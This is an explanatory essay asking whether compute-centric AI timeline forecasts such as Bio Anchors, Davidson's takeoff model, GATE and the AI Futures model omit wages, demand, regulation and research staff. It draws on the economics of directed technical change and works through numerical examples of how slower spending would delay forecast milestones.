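# Do compute-based AI forecasts leave out economic and institutional drivers of progress?

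## The question and the two bodies of work behind it

In a compute-centric forecast of artificial intelligence (AI), the abilities of future systems depend mainly on how much computation goes into them and how efficiently their software uses it. Several well-known predictions of when AI will take over AI research use this approach. Economists who study invention instead treat a new technology as something people produce when wages, prices and market size make it worth producing. The question is whether compute-centric forecasts go wrong by leaving out these economic drivers, and whether law and education are also missing drivers.

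In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, predicted that AI would automate more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. This is the median of his simulations and assumes current rates of growth in computing and algorithms. Kwa set two of the model's inputs in advance for each year. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Human research labour doubles every year until 2029, then grows by 10% a year.

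Three years of that growth multiply computing power by almost 18 and human labour by 8. The forecast date therefore depends on customers paying for AI, or investors expecting them to, so that somebody buys the chips. Laboratories must also find eight times as much research labour at salaries they can afford. The date depends on government policy too, because Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. He says his model does not track how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress. Economists call an input exogenous when the modeller supplies it from outside, as Kwa does here, and endogenous when the model calculates it. Investment is endogenous in the economic model *GATE* (2025), for instance, so a compute-based forecast can include the economy.

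### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware capacity to perform them. Training is when a system learns from data, and running it means using it afterward. Researchers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

The same number of calculations now produces more capable AI because software has improved. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines this software progress (usually called "algorithmic progress") as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a better method lets a laboratory match last year's system with a tenth of the calculations, the efficiency gain is ten. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by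 that gain, so a training run of the same physical size now has ten times the effective compute.

Forecasters then measure how fast effective compute has grown and extrapolate the trend. Growth this fast is easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten, because growth rates that would be multiplied can be added instead. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs. Epoch's post on software progress gives a best guess of tenfold a year, or 1 OOM. Together that makes 1.7 OOMs a year, a fiftyfold increase. A forecaster who believes that some milestone needs 6 OOMs more effective compute than today's best system had would therefore expect to reach it in about three and a half years (6 divided by 1.7).

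The software part of the forecast is very uncertain. The post's 80% interval for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put the same milestone anywhere from two and a half to six years away. The hardware part looks firmer, but it depends a good deal on economics. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of training the largest systems has risen 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOMs), while chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year (0.17 OOMs). Together these make up the 0.7 OOMs of yearly growth in training compute. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same period, so the split is rough, but about three quarters of that growth (counted in OOMs) has come from higher spending. If spending levelled off and everything else carried on, the milestone would be about five years away instead of three and a half.

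Software progress may itself depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on how much efficiency particular innovations bring at different scales of training. Its extrapolations attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they account for (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit grows with scale, above all the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. On that reading, laboratories got much of their software progress by scaling up a few good ideas, and a slowdown in compute would slow software progress too. Epoch AI's post takes the finding seriously but notes that the experiments stop around 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It suggests that better training data may explain much of the remaining progress. If so, part of what is counted as algorithmic progress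 also depends on money, because laboratories spend billions of dollars on data.

These trend lines already reflect what customers, investors and governments did between 2020 and now, so a forecaster who extends them has not ignored money altogether. The forecaster does assume that these groups will continue at the same pace. Checking that assumption requires a theory of why people pay for invention, because compute figures alone are not enough.

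### From Hicks to directed technical change

Induced innovation is invention whose amount or direction responds to prices, wages or market size. According to *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014), the British economist John Hicks seems to have been the first to discuss it, in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Hicks held that a change in the relative prices of the factors of production (labour, capital, land) is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions will tend to save whichever factor has become relatively expensive. He argued that inventors had mostly found ways to save labour because Europe's stock of capital had grown faster than its workforce over several centuries, making labour expensive relative to machines.

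By the 1960s a number of economists thought Hicks's argument was wrong. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) sets out their case by quoting W. E. G. Salter. On this view, a business wants to cut its total costs, so when wages rise it welcomes any invention that does this, whether it saves labour or capital, and has no reason to look for labour-saving inventions in particular. The critics held that Hicks had confused invention with the use of existing machines to replace workers.

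Charles Kennedy found a way round part of this in 1964. He supposed that inventors face a trade-off, in which faster progress in making labour productive means slower progress in making the other factor productive, and that firms choose the mix that cuts their costs fastest. Write $g_L$ for the yearly improvement in labour's productivity, $g_Z$ for the improvement in the other factor's, and $s$ for the other factor's share of income. Then the firm wants the largest possible value of

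$$R = (1-s)\,g_L + s\,g_Z.$$

If wages make up 70% of a firm's costs, a 1% improvement in labour's productivity saves about 0.7% of costs, while the same improvement in machines saves only 0.3%, so the firm has more reason to improve labour's productivity. This incentive depends on labour's share of costs rather than on the wage itself. A higher wage raises that share only when firms cannot easily switch to machines.

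As Acemoglu points out, nobody in Kennedy's model had a good reason to pay for the inventions. If a firm chooses its technology as well as its workers and machines, then doubling all of them more than doubles its output, and the usual model of many small firms taking market prices as given no longer works. Economists couldn't fix this until decades later, when they had worked out how to model firms with some monopoly power.

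Meanwhile Jacob Schmookler had studied how demand shapes invention. Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, treated inventions as goods with a supply and a demand. Supply depends on the number of skilled people and on existing knowledge, and demand depends on economic conditions. He argued against the view that technology grows automatically out of existing knowledge, in a process "largely independent of economic life", because it cannot explain why some inventions come long after the knowledge they need, or why people make only some of the inventions that knowledge allows. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, reduces the theory to two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread and flexible, and follows profit. The second is that larger markets attract more invention, partly because it is more profitable there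 and partly because talented people encounter the market's problems more often. Schmookler granted that chemical and electronics firms, for instance, had an advantage as inventors because they could draw on rich and growing bodies of science, but he thought that demand determined what they used it for.

A forecast that only extrapolates compute comes close to the view Schmookler attacked, since progress in it depends only on earlier progress and the passage of time. The better forecasts take more into account.

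The modern theory, directed technical change, took shape in Daron Acemoglu's work from 1998 onwards. It fills Kennedy's hole by separating the people who use technology from those who invent it. Inventors develop machines that suit one kind of worker or another, hold a temporary monopoly on each, and go where the profit is. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, showed that two forces then pull on them. The price effect draws them towards scarce factors, because whatever a scarce factor makes sells for more. The market size effect draws them towards abundant ones, because more workers means more buyers for the machine. Which force wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one factor can stand in for the other. (An elasticity in general is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent.)

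Hémous and Olsen (2021), in *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics*, give the algebra for low-skilled and high-skilled workers. When the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is above one, the market-size effect dominates, and a growing supply of graduates leads inventors to build more tools for graduates. If the elasticity is high enough, those tools can raise graduates' relative pay even as their numbers grow, whereas a simple supply-and-demand diagram predicts that it would fall.

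Software engineers illustrate both forces. They are expensive, so a tool that saves an hour of their time is worth a lot, and there are many of them, so the tool has many buyers. This reasoning suggests that AI companies would put unusual effort into coding. The basic models deal with machines that make a worker more productive. Economists needed newer models, which Hémous and Olsen also survey, for machines that take over the worker's task altogether.

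Effective compute is a single number with no such direction. A higher number means a more capable system, whatever the system is for. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular AI forecasts, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that treating training compute as a single quantity that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

### Capability, use and economic effect

Whether a missing driver matters depends on what is being forecast. Capability forecasts estimate what AI could do, forecasts of use estimate how much work people will actually hand over to it, and economic forecasts estimate the resulting changes in output, wages and jobs. An AI system might be able to draft a sound contract years before most law firms let it, and firms might let it for years before the effect was visible in national statistics. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* bases its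 whole outlook on this point, describing a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, guessed that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He guessed that actually deploying AI, from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, would take about ten years, provided the AI did what its developers intended. Deployment would be slower because technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations that stand to lose would resist, and people would hesitate to hand important decisions to machines. He was not confident in either figure. But a forecast that left out all of these obstacles could be badly wrong about deployment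 even if it were right about capabilities.

Davidson expected much shorter delays within AI research, where regulation is less restrictive and laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems. Many headline milestones fall in this area. Kwa's concerns the automation of AI research, and the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. A rule that keeps AI out of hospitals would have little direct effect on when that point is reached, though it would matter a great deal for a forecast of health spending.

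People who argue about AI often run these questions together. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank's account of expert views on AI and work, describes an "alarmed" camp that expects rapid progress and easy adoption and a "patient" camp that expects technical limits and slow adoption. The two beliefs in each pair don't have to go together. Someone who expects AI to improve very fast but firms to change slowly should trust a compute-centric forecast of capability and ignore what it implies about jobs.

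Adoption and capability are not fully separate, because revenue from AI use helps fund more capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes how growing revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. If hospitals, banks and law firms stopped buying AI, training runs would eventually be smaller. An obstacle to adoption can therefore affect a capability forecast, though with a delay and less strongly.

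Some omissions are deliberate, because the forecast is meant to hold only if a stated assumption is true. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has said that its dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. By its own account, it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none, so readers could not tell whether the earlier dates accounted for a slowdown.

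The factors that a compute-centric forecast leaves out can speed up progress as well as slow it down. Demand has already sped up growth in computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Davidson expected demand to have a similar effect later on. He estimated that AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks might add around $10 trillion a year to world output. He compared that with about $120 billion a year of spending on AI software and hardware research, which leaves investors a lot of room to spend more. A single factor can also work in both directions. High pay for software engineers makes it harder for laboratories to double their research staff every year, as Kwa's forecast requires, but it also raises what customers will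 pay for an AI that can program.

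## What the main forecasts include and leave out

Because a trend line carries the effects of whatever produced it, a yes or a no is not enough when checking a forecast for wages, demand, regulation and research staff. Each of them can stand in one of four relations to a forecast:

- Modelled: the forecast calculates the driver from other things in the model, so the driver can change as AI improves.
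- Hidden inside a trend: the forecaster supplies a growth rate, or a coefficient estimated from past data, that reflects what the driver did before. This works for as long as the driver keeps behaving the same way.
- Set aside by a condition: the forecaster says that the forecast holds only if the driver stays out of the way.
- Absent: a change in the driver would make no difference to the forecast, and no trend in it carries the driver's effect.

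"Wages" here means the pay of people whose work AI might take over, because that pay should steer invention if Hicks and Acemoglu are right. "Demand" means customers' spending on AI and investment by people who expect that spending. "Research staff" means the number of capable researchers that laboratories can hire.

### Bio Anchors

The oldest of the five forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system to match the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

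The calculation multiplies three quantities, and Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses the same three:

$$E = S \times H \times M.$$

$E$ is the effective compute in the largest training run, $S$ is software efficiency relative to 2020, $H$ is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and $M$ is the number of dollars spent on computing for that run. The forecast date is the year in which $E$ reaches the estimated requirement.

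According to Davidson, Cotra assumed that software and hardware would each double every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would rise to about $200 billion and then grow by only 3% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy. Once spending slows, software and hardware would each add 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and spending would add 0.013, or about a twentieth of the progress.

As Davidson describes it, Bio Anchors leaves out wages and regulation, and it does not model whether a $200 billion training run would be worth the price. Cotra instead assumed a path for spending, based more on judgement about the future than on past data, so demand is included only implicitly. The supply of researchers is also implicit, in the assumed doubling time for software efficiency. Most measurements in particular fields show the efficiency of algorithms doubling every one to two years. Cotra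 assumed slower doubling, and Davidson used the same figure in his own forecast. He estimated that a faster rate would bring forward his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could readily do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, by two to five years.

### How research effort becomes progress

In Bio Anchors, software improves at a fixed rate however much research people do. Davidson, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project have each built models around an idea production function instead, an equation that turns research effort and past discoveries into new progress. Economists use such equations to study growth in the whole economy, and the version here goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. In *GATE*, Epoch AI writes it for software as

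$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}.$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency. $I$ is spending on software research, and $\theta$ sets how productive research is overall. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much extra progress comes from doing more research at once, and it is below one if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent $\phi$ describes the effect of past success. If it is positive, each further gain takes more research because people find the easy ideas first. If it is negative, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. GATE has a second equation of the same form for hardware, and it slows growth in both software and hardware as they approach theoretical limits.

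When $\lambda$ equals one and $\phi$ is positive, the equation has a simple solution,

$$S^{\phi} = \phi\,\theta\,R,$$

where $R$ is all the research spending to date. Every doubling of $R$ then produces $1/\phi$ doublings of software efficiency. Davidson fitted his own version to historical data and got about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For hardware he got about 5 doublings of calculations per dollar. If we ignore his allowance for researchers getting in each other's way, that makes $\phi$ about 0.8 for software and 0.2 for hardware. He considers the software figure uncertain, since it depends on what he calls a shaky estimate of how fast research spending has grown.

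With these numbers, software progress depends heavily on growing budgets. Davidson expects cumulative spending on software research to grow 25% a year once the world takes AI seriously, which gives 31% annual growth in software efficiency. If annual budgets then stayed flat, both growth rates would fall by half over four years.

The equation measures research input as spending, but the amount of research that money buys depends on researchers' pay. If a laboratory doubles its budget and most of the increase goes on higher pay for the same people, $I$ doubles but the amount of research does not. Davidson recognised this problem. He thought spending on hardware research might more than double in one quick step, but he wasn't sure the sector "could productively absorb that much money", and he says his forecast concerns inputs after adjusting for quality. Epoch AI chose total spending as the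 input to GATE to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately. It suggests that users who believe human researchers are the bottleneck should lower $\lambda$. In both models, then, a shortage of researchers can appear only as a weaker return on research spending or as a lower growth rate that the user enters.

The equation also doesn't explain where the spending comes from. Each model needs a separate rule for that, and any economics in the model is mostly in this rule.

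### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson used this model to estimate that about three years would separate AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks from AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take $10^{36}$ FLOP and that reaching the 20% level would take four orders of magnitude less, though he finds a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The other main inputs are the growth of investment, the returns to research, and how much the tasks AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others.

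*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a model built around three production functions, covering goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and compute takes over more of the tasks as AI improves. The model takes the total supply of labour and the general level of productivity as given. At each step, it calculates the largest training run, works out which tasks AI can now do, and uses the extra output and research to calculate the next run.

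If AI takes over a share $x$ of all tasks, workers move into the remaining ones, which raises output by a factor of at least $1/(1-x)$. Output can rise further because AI soon does its tasks in much greater quantity than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck puts the upper limit at $1/(1-x)^3$. Automating a fifth of tasks would therefore raise output by a factor of 1.25 to about 2, and automating half would raise it by a factor of 2 to 8. In the model, AI speeds up its own development by raising research output in the same way.

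The rule for spending depends on a moment Davidson calls "wake up", when people realise how valuable AI could be. In his best guess, this happens once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI computing doubles about every three years, and the share of computing used for the largest training run triples every year until it hits a cap. Human labour for software research grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and the labour and capital for hardware research grow by 17% instead of 4%. He based these rates on loose comparisons, including the growth of chip sales, the expansion of wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

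Davidson's model includes demand only minimally. Better AI leads to more spending, but the growth rates of spending after wake-up are his guesses, and they would be the same whether AI companies made large profits or none. He suggests that the money might come from companies reinvesting their revenue or from investors who have seen an impressive demonstration, but he models neither in detail, and he lists the model's "hacky assumptions" about investment among its limitations. The model also ties spending on training to the growth of the world economy, which is less arbitrary. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster.

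Using the same estimates of the compute that AGI needs, Davidson got a median of 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors. He attributes about six years of difference to AI speeding up research and economic growth, and only about two to his assumption of higher spending. Other features of his model push the date later.

Davidson's model assumes that AI systems are put to work as soon as they are developed, and that workers whose tasks are automated move to new ones immediately. He acknowledges that these assumptions make the model's timeline too short. In his personal estimates, he lengthened the time from 20% to 100% automation by about 30% to allow for such delays and for the work of gathering data. The model leaves out regulation, and his estimates allow for ordinary caution but not for an unusually large deliberate slowdown, such as companies holding back systems for more than six months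 because they fear a catastrophe.

Pay enters the model only through the weight Davidson gives each task, which is based on the task's economic value in 2020. An hour of a surgeon's work therefore counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. But the weights never change, and the order in which AI masters tasks depends on how much compute they need, not on wages. If nurses' pay doubled between now and 2030, developers in this model would have no extra reason to build AI for nursing.

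### GATE

Epoch AI published GATE in March 2025 and replaced the guessed growth rates with a decision. A single imaginary planner runs the world economy and tries to give people as much consumption as possible over time, counting later consumption for less. In each period the planner divides the world's output $Y$:

$$L\,c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K \le Y.$$

Here $L$ is the number of people and $c$ is consumption per person. The other terms are investment in computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. Money spent on chips can't go into consumption, so the planner buys chips only if the later benefits are large enough. This makes investment endogenous in GATE.

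The benefits come from automation. Let $T$ be the effective compute that automates every task and $C_0$ the lower amount at which AI first goes beyond the small share $f_0$ that it can do already. Between those two points, the share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log C-\log C_0}{\log T-\log C_0}.$$

With Davidson's numbers, for example, $T$ would be $10^{36}$ and $C_0$ would be $10^{32}$, and each tenfold increase in $C$ between them would automate a quarter of the tasks not already automated at $C_0$. $C$ is the size of the largest training run plus an allowance for letting the system think for longer about hard tasks. Epoch AI sets the starting value of $f_0$ so that the model's spending on computing, as a share of world output, matches the actual share today.

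Rising costs and depreciation stop the planner from buying everything at once. The cost of new computing capacity rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and the specialised equipment is hard to produce quickly. Hardware also loses around 30% of its value a year. But the basic version of the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation needs, which no real investor does. Users can make the planner uncertain about this, and therefore more cautious. They can also lower the returns it expects from research, to imitate companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries.

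GATE models demand more fully than the other four forecasts, but a planner determines that demand. The model has no competing laboratories, no customers choosing between products and no investors who lose confidence at the same time. Epoch AI acknowledges that it "cannot capture how market concentration might affect AI firms' decisions" about releasing their systems, and that it does not produce prices, wages or interest rates. The missing outputs limit how far anyone can test the model, because wages and interest rates are among the first places where investors' and employers' expectations would show up.

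Leaving out wages also means that a shortage of particular workers cannot change the order in which GATE automates tasks. The model ranks all tasks from simple to complex, and AI automates them in that order as compute grows. The planner can speed up or delay automation, and can leave a task to people if running the AI costs too much. But according to a footnote, the framework allows "the timing but not the order of automation to respond to economic incentives". In Acemoglu's theory, a shortage of accountants would give inventors a reason to work on accounting software sooner. In GATE, it could not move accounting ahead of simpler tasks. Epoch AI cites research on directed technical change as evidence that wages and automation influence each other, but says it left the effect out because including it would require more computation and because labour markets are only a limited focus of the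 model.

A shortage of labour still has some influence on the planner. GATE treats tasks as complements, so a large amount of one cannot easily make up for a small amount of another. As AI takes over some tasks, the ones that still need people increasingly limit total output, and automating them becomes more valuable. People move freely to whatever work remains in the default version and never move in the alternative. Epoch AI describes these as the two extremes and leaves the cases in between for later.

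Users of Epoch AI's model can limit the size of training runs or tax hardware and see the effects, but they have to add these policies themselves. The model doesn't make governments more likely to act as AI gets more powerful or puts more people out of work. Epoch AI says future versions may include rules that restrict the automation of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges.

### AI in 2030

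Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned and that appeared in September 2025, uses a much simpler method. It contains no planner and no idea production function. Epoch AI extends the trend in training compute,

$$C_t = C_0\, g^{\,t},$$

where $g$, the yearly growth factor, is between 4 and 5, and then asks what else would have to be true. Fourfold growth for five years multiplies compute by about 1,000, which takes the largest training run to around $10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI uses this to predict scores on existing tests of AI and does not try to date AGI, because it thinks nobody knows how much compute AGI would take.

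Continuing the trend requires more spending. Epoch AI calculates that the hardware for such a run would cost about $200 billion, and that the cost of developing the largest models has grown about 2.5-fold a year (it now puts that growth at 3.5-fold). As evidence that the money will be available, it notes that the leading developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and that companies had already committed to building the hardware the trend implies up to 2028. Epoch uses this evidence only to check its forecast, so the compute figure would be the same without it. The checks are also not fully independent, because revenue, investment and compute all grew fast during the same boom, and whatever ended one of the trends would probably end the others.

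The total computing power of installed AI chips was growing only 2.3-fold a year. Training runs could grow faster because a single large run used only about 2.5% of that total while it was running. If training compute grew fourfold a year and the total 2.3-fold, one run would need about 40% of all installed AI computing power after five years. At fivefold growth, it would need more than the total. The trend therefore depends in part on each run using a larger share of installed computing power, and after 2030 it could continue only if the world bought chips much faster. Davidson's cap on the share of computing power that one run can use makes this limit explicit.

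Epoch AI also lists the changes it thinks would most plausibly break the trends. The first is a change in how society manages AI development, such as a shift in investor sentiment or tight regulation. The second is a shortage of supplies for large computing clusters, such as chips or energy. The third is a change in how people produce AI. For instance, AI could take over much of the research, which could push progress above the trend. Elsewhere in the report, Epoch AI adds that an economic downturn or war could interrupt investment. It regards investment as the largest uncertainty for compute, because investors have to keep believing in future returns, and that belief can't be inferred from trends in AI capabilities.

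Epoch AI's list includes both demand and regulation. Its forecast describes a world in which current trends continue, and it names tight regulation as something that could end them, so the forecast assumes that such regulation does not happen. It accounts for regulation more directly when it discusses particular industries. For example, it expects few benefits from AI in newly approved medicines by 2030, because a drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so the drugs that will be approved by then are already in trials.

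Research staff get less attention. Epoch AI reports that computing accounts for about half the cost of developing a leading model and that researchers' pay is the largest remaining cost. It expects computing's share to grow, but with significant uncertainty, because there is little public data on how fast staff costs are rising. The forecast assumes that algorithms will keep improving but does not estimate how many people that will take.

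### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. The forecasters start from METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans. They guess the time horizon an Automated Coder would have and use it to estimate the effective compute needed for one. From there the model has three stages. AI takes over coding in a leading laboratory, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments (a skill the project calls research taste), and finally improves itself well beyond them.

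The project's idea production function is more detailed than GATE's. Software progress depends on coding, compute for experiments and research taste, and new ideas get harder to find. For the last stage, the forecasters consider what would happen if only research taste improved, with no extra compute or coding. In the project's earlier model, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took 70% as long as the one before, so all the remaining doublings together would take just over three times as long as the first of them. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so progress slows unless compute keeps growing, and funding therefore still matters after AI has replaced the researchers. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster even without extra compute or coding.

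Compute and human research labour enter as projections that the forecasters make in advance. They considered economic limits when making these projections, writing that growth in these inputs may slow because of limits on "chip production, investment, recruiting pipelines, energy, etc." Readers can also see how many researchers the model assumes. But demand and hiring affect the forecast only through these projections, so in the model higher salaries don't attract more researchers and disappointing sales don't reduce the number of chips.

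The project's own revision shows the size of this effect. Its April 2025 model, which accompanied the AI 2027 scenario, put a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in January 2027. With comparable settings, the December model gives December 2031. The forecasters attribute about one year of this five-year difference to slower projected growth in compute and research labour, and about two to a smaller speed-up of research by AI that cannot yet do all the coding. They attribute the rest to counting compute for experiments as an input to research and to new estimates of other quantities.

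The forecasters acknowledge that data supports some of the numbers in their model and "the rest are intuitive guesses". They assume that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and they leave out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. One of them, Eli, moved his own median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model.

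The revision of August 2026 added two alternatives to time horizon. One is based on the revenue of AI companies. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the project also gives it in a simplified form. Let $u$ be the uplift today, $u^*$ the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and $d$ the time in which $u-1$ doubles. The wait is then

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{u^*-1}{u-1}.$$

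One forecaster's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20, which gives about 21 months. This shortcut uses a single growth rate in place of separate inputs for chips, budgets and staff. The full model still uses the projected curves.

In the same revision, the project added the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which sets government intervention aside. How the condition applies to investment is less clear. A collapse in investment would not be a technical obstacle either, but the model's compute projection already allows for ordinary limits on what investors will pay. The condition probably excludes deliberate slowdowns but leaves the compute curve dependent on investors behaving roughly as the forecasters expect.

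### The forecasts side by side

A few entries in the table are judgement calls. Davidson's wake-up rule could be classed as "hidden inside a trend", since he chose the growth rates himself, but spending in his model responds to what AI can do. Research staff in GATE could be classed as "absent", because the model covers research spending but not researchers. However, past hiring still affects the returns to research spending, which Epoch AI bases on estimates in the existing literature.

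Wages are absent from all five, since a forecaster who predicts effective compute never has to ask which workers are expensive.

| Forecast | Wages | Demand | Regulation | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Absent | Hidden inside a trend | Absent | Hidden inside a trend |
| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Absent | Modelled (assumed jump at wake-up) | Absent | Hidden inside a trend |
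| *GATE* (March 2025) | Absent | Modelled (by a planner) | Absent (users can add a cap or tax) | Hidden inside a trend |
| Epoch AI, AI in 2030 (September 2025) | Absent | Hidden inside a trend | Set aside by a condition | Hidden inside a trend |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025, revised August 2026) | Absent | Hidden inside a trend | Set aside by a condition | Hidden inside a trend |

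## Testing whether an omission changes the forecast

None of the five forecasts includes wages, and most of them estimate demand and research staff from past trends. These omissions would be harmless if the drivers affected AI only through compute. For example, when programmers become more expensive, companies pay more for AI that can program, so AI laboratories earn more and buy more chips. When a local authority refuses permission for a data centre, some chips cannot be installed. If every effect worked this way, the growth of training compute would already reflect pay, demand and law, and adding them separately would count them twice.

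The best defence of compute-centric forecasting is that the compute trend already reflects economic and institutional drivers, and the record gives this some support. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. The earliest models in its data came from universities such as Montreal and Bonn. By July 2026 the most expensive training run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg compiles from Epoch AI's database. The people paying for AI and their reasons for doing so changed almost completely, yet compute kept growing at roughly the same rate. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2015 would have got today's training compute about right without foreseeing the market for chatbots.

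In AI in 2030, Epoch AI argues that forecasters should start from the trend, examine its causes, and expect it to continue unless something obvious will stop it. Epoch AI also suggests that the trend might sustain itself, because investors have reason to keep spending if more compute reliably produces more capable AI and more capable AI is worth more money. This reasoning is partly circular, since the spending depends on what investors believe it will achieve. A boom based on that belief can last for years and end quickly once the belief fades.

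The defence only fully covers compute that somebody has already bought. Future compute must also be forecast, and it depends partly on future wages, customers and laws. Extending the trend is a safe shortcut as long as those drivers keep affecting compute growth about as strongly as before.

The shortcut fails when a driver's trend is about to change. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an example from June 2026, when capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, and their past spending is a poor guide to how much lenders will provide. The laboratories showed no slowdown in November, when Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

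A long horizon also weakens the defence, because the drivers have more time to change. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. The trend in training compute is 16 years old, so by this rule it could plausibly reach the early 2040s. But sales of AI chips have grown at their present rate only since 2024, so the rule gives little support to a 2035 forecast that relies on chip sales.

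Finally, a driver may affect AI progress without changing the amount of compute. If the United States stopped admitting foreign AI researchers, software progress would probably slow even if laboratories bought just as many chips. High wages in an occupation may also lead developers to work on automating that occupation first, which a measure of compute would not show.

### Putting a number on an omitted driver

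To judge an omission, a reader can ask how much the driver would change the growth of effective compute. Because effective compute is the product of software efficiency $S$, calculations per dollar $H$ and dollars spent $M$, the growth rates of the three add, as Davidson points out:

$$g_E = g_S + g_H + g_M.$$

Each $g$ is a growth rate in OOMs a year. If a milestone needs $G$ OOMs more effective compute than today's best system had, and the rates stay constant, the wait in years is

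$$t = \frac{G}{g_S+g_H+g_M}.$$

An omitted driver can change the date only by changing one of these four quantities. For example, a shortage of researchers would lower $g_S$, and a loss of customers would lower $g_M$.

Suppose a milestone is 4 OOMs away. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and spending on the largest run grows 3.2-fold, so physical compute grows about 4.5-fold. Software efficiency triples every year. These numbers are round and illustrative. The compute figure is in line with growth since 2010, and the software figure is on the cautious side. The table shows what happens if spending growth drops to 1.5-fold a year.

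| | Software | Hardware | Spending | Effective compute | Years to 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 3× | 1.4× | 3.2× | 13.4× (1.13 OOMs) | 3.5 |
| Spending slows, software unaffected | 3× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 6.3× (0.80 OOMs) | 5.0 |
| Spending slows, software slows in proportion to compute | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 3.6× (0.56 OOMs) | 7.2 |

When spending slows, growth in physical compute falls by about half, from 0.65 to 0.32 OOMs a year. If software progress also falls by about half, the wait roughly doubles. The slowdown therefore adds from a year and a half to more than three and a half years to the forecast, depending on how closely software progress follows compute.

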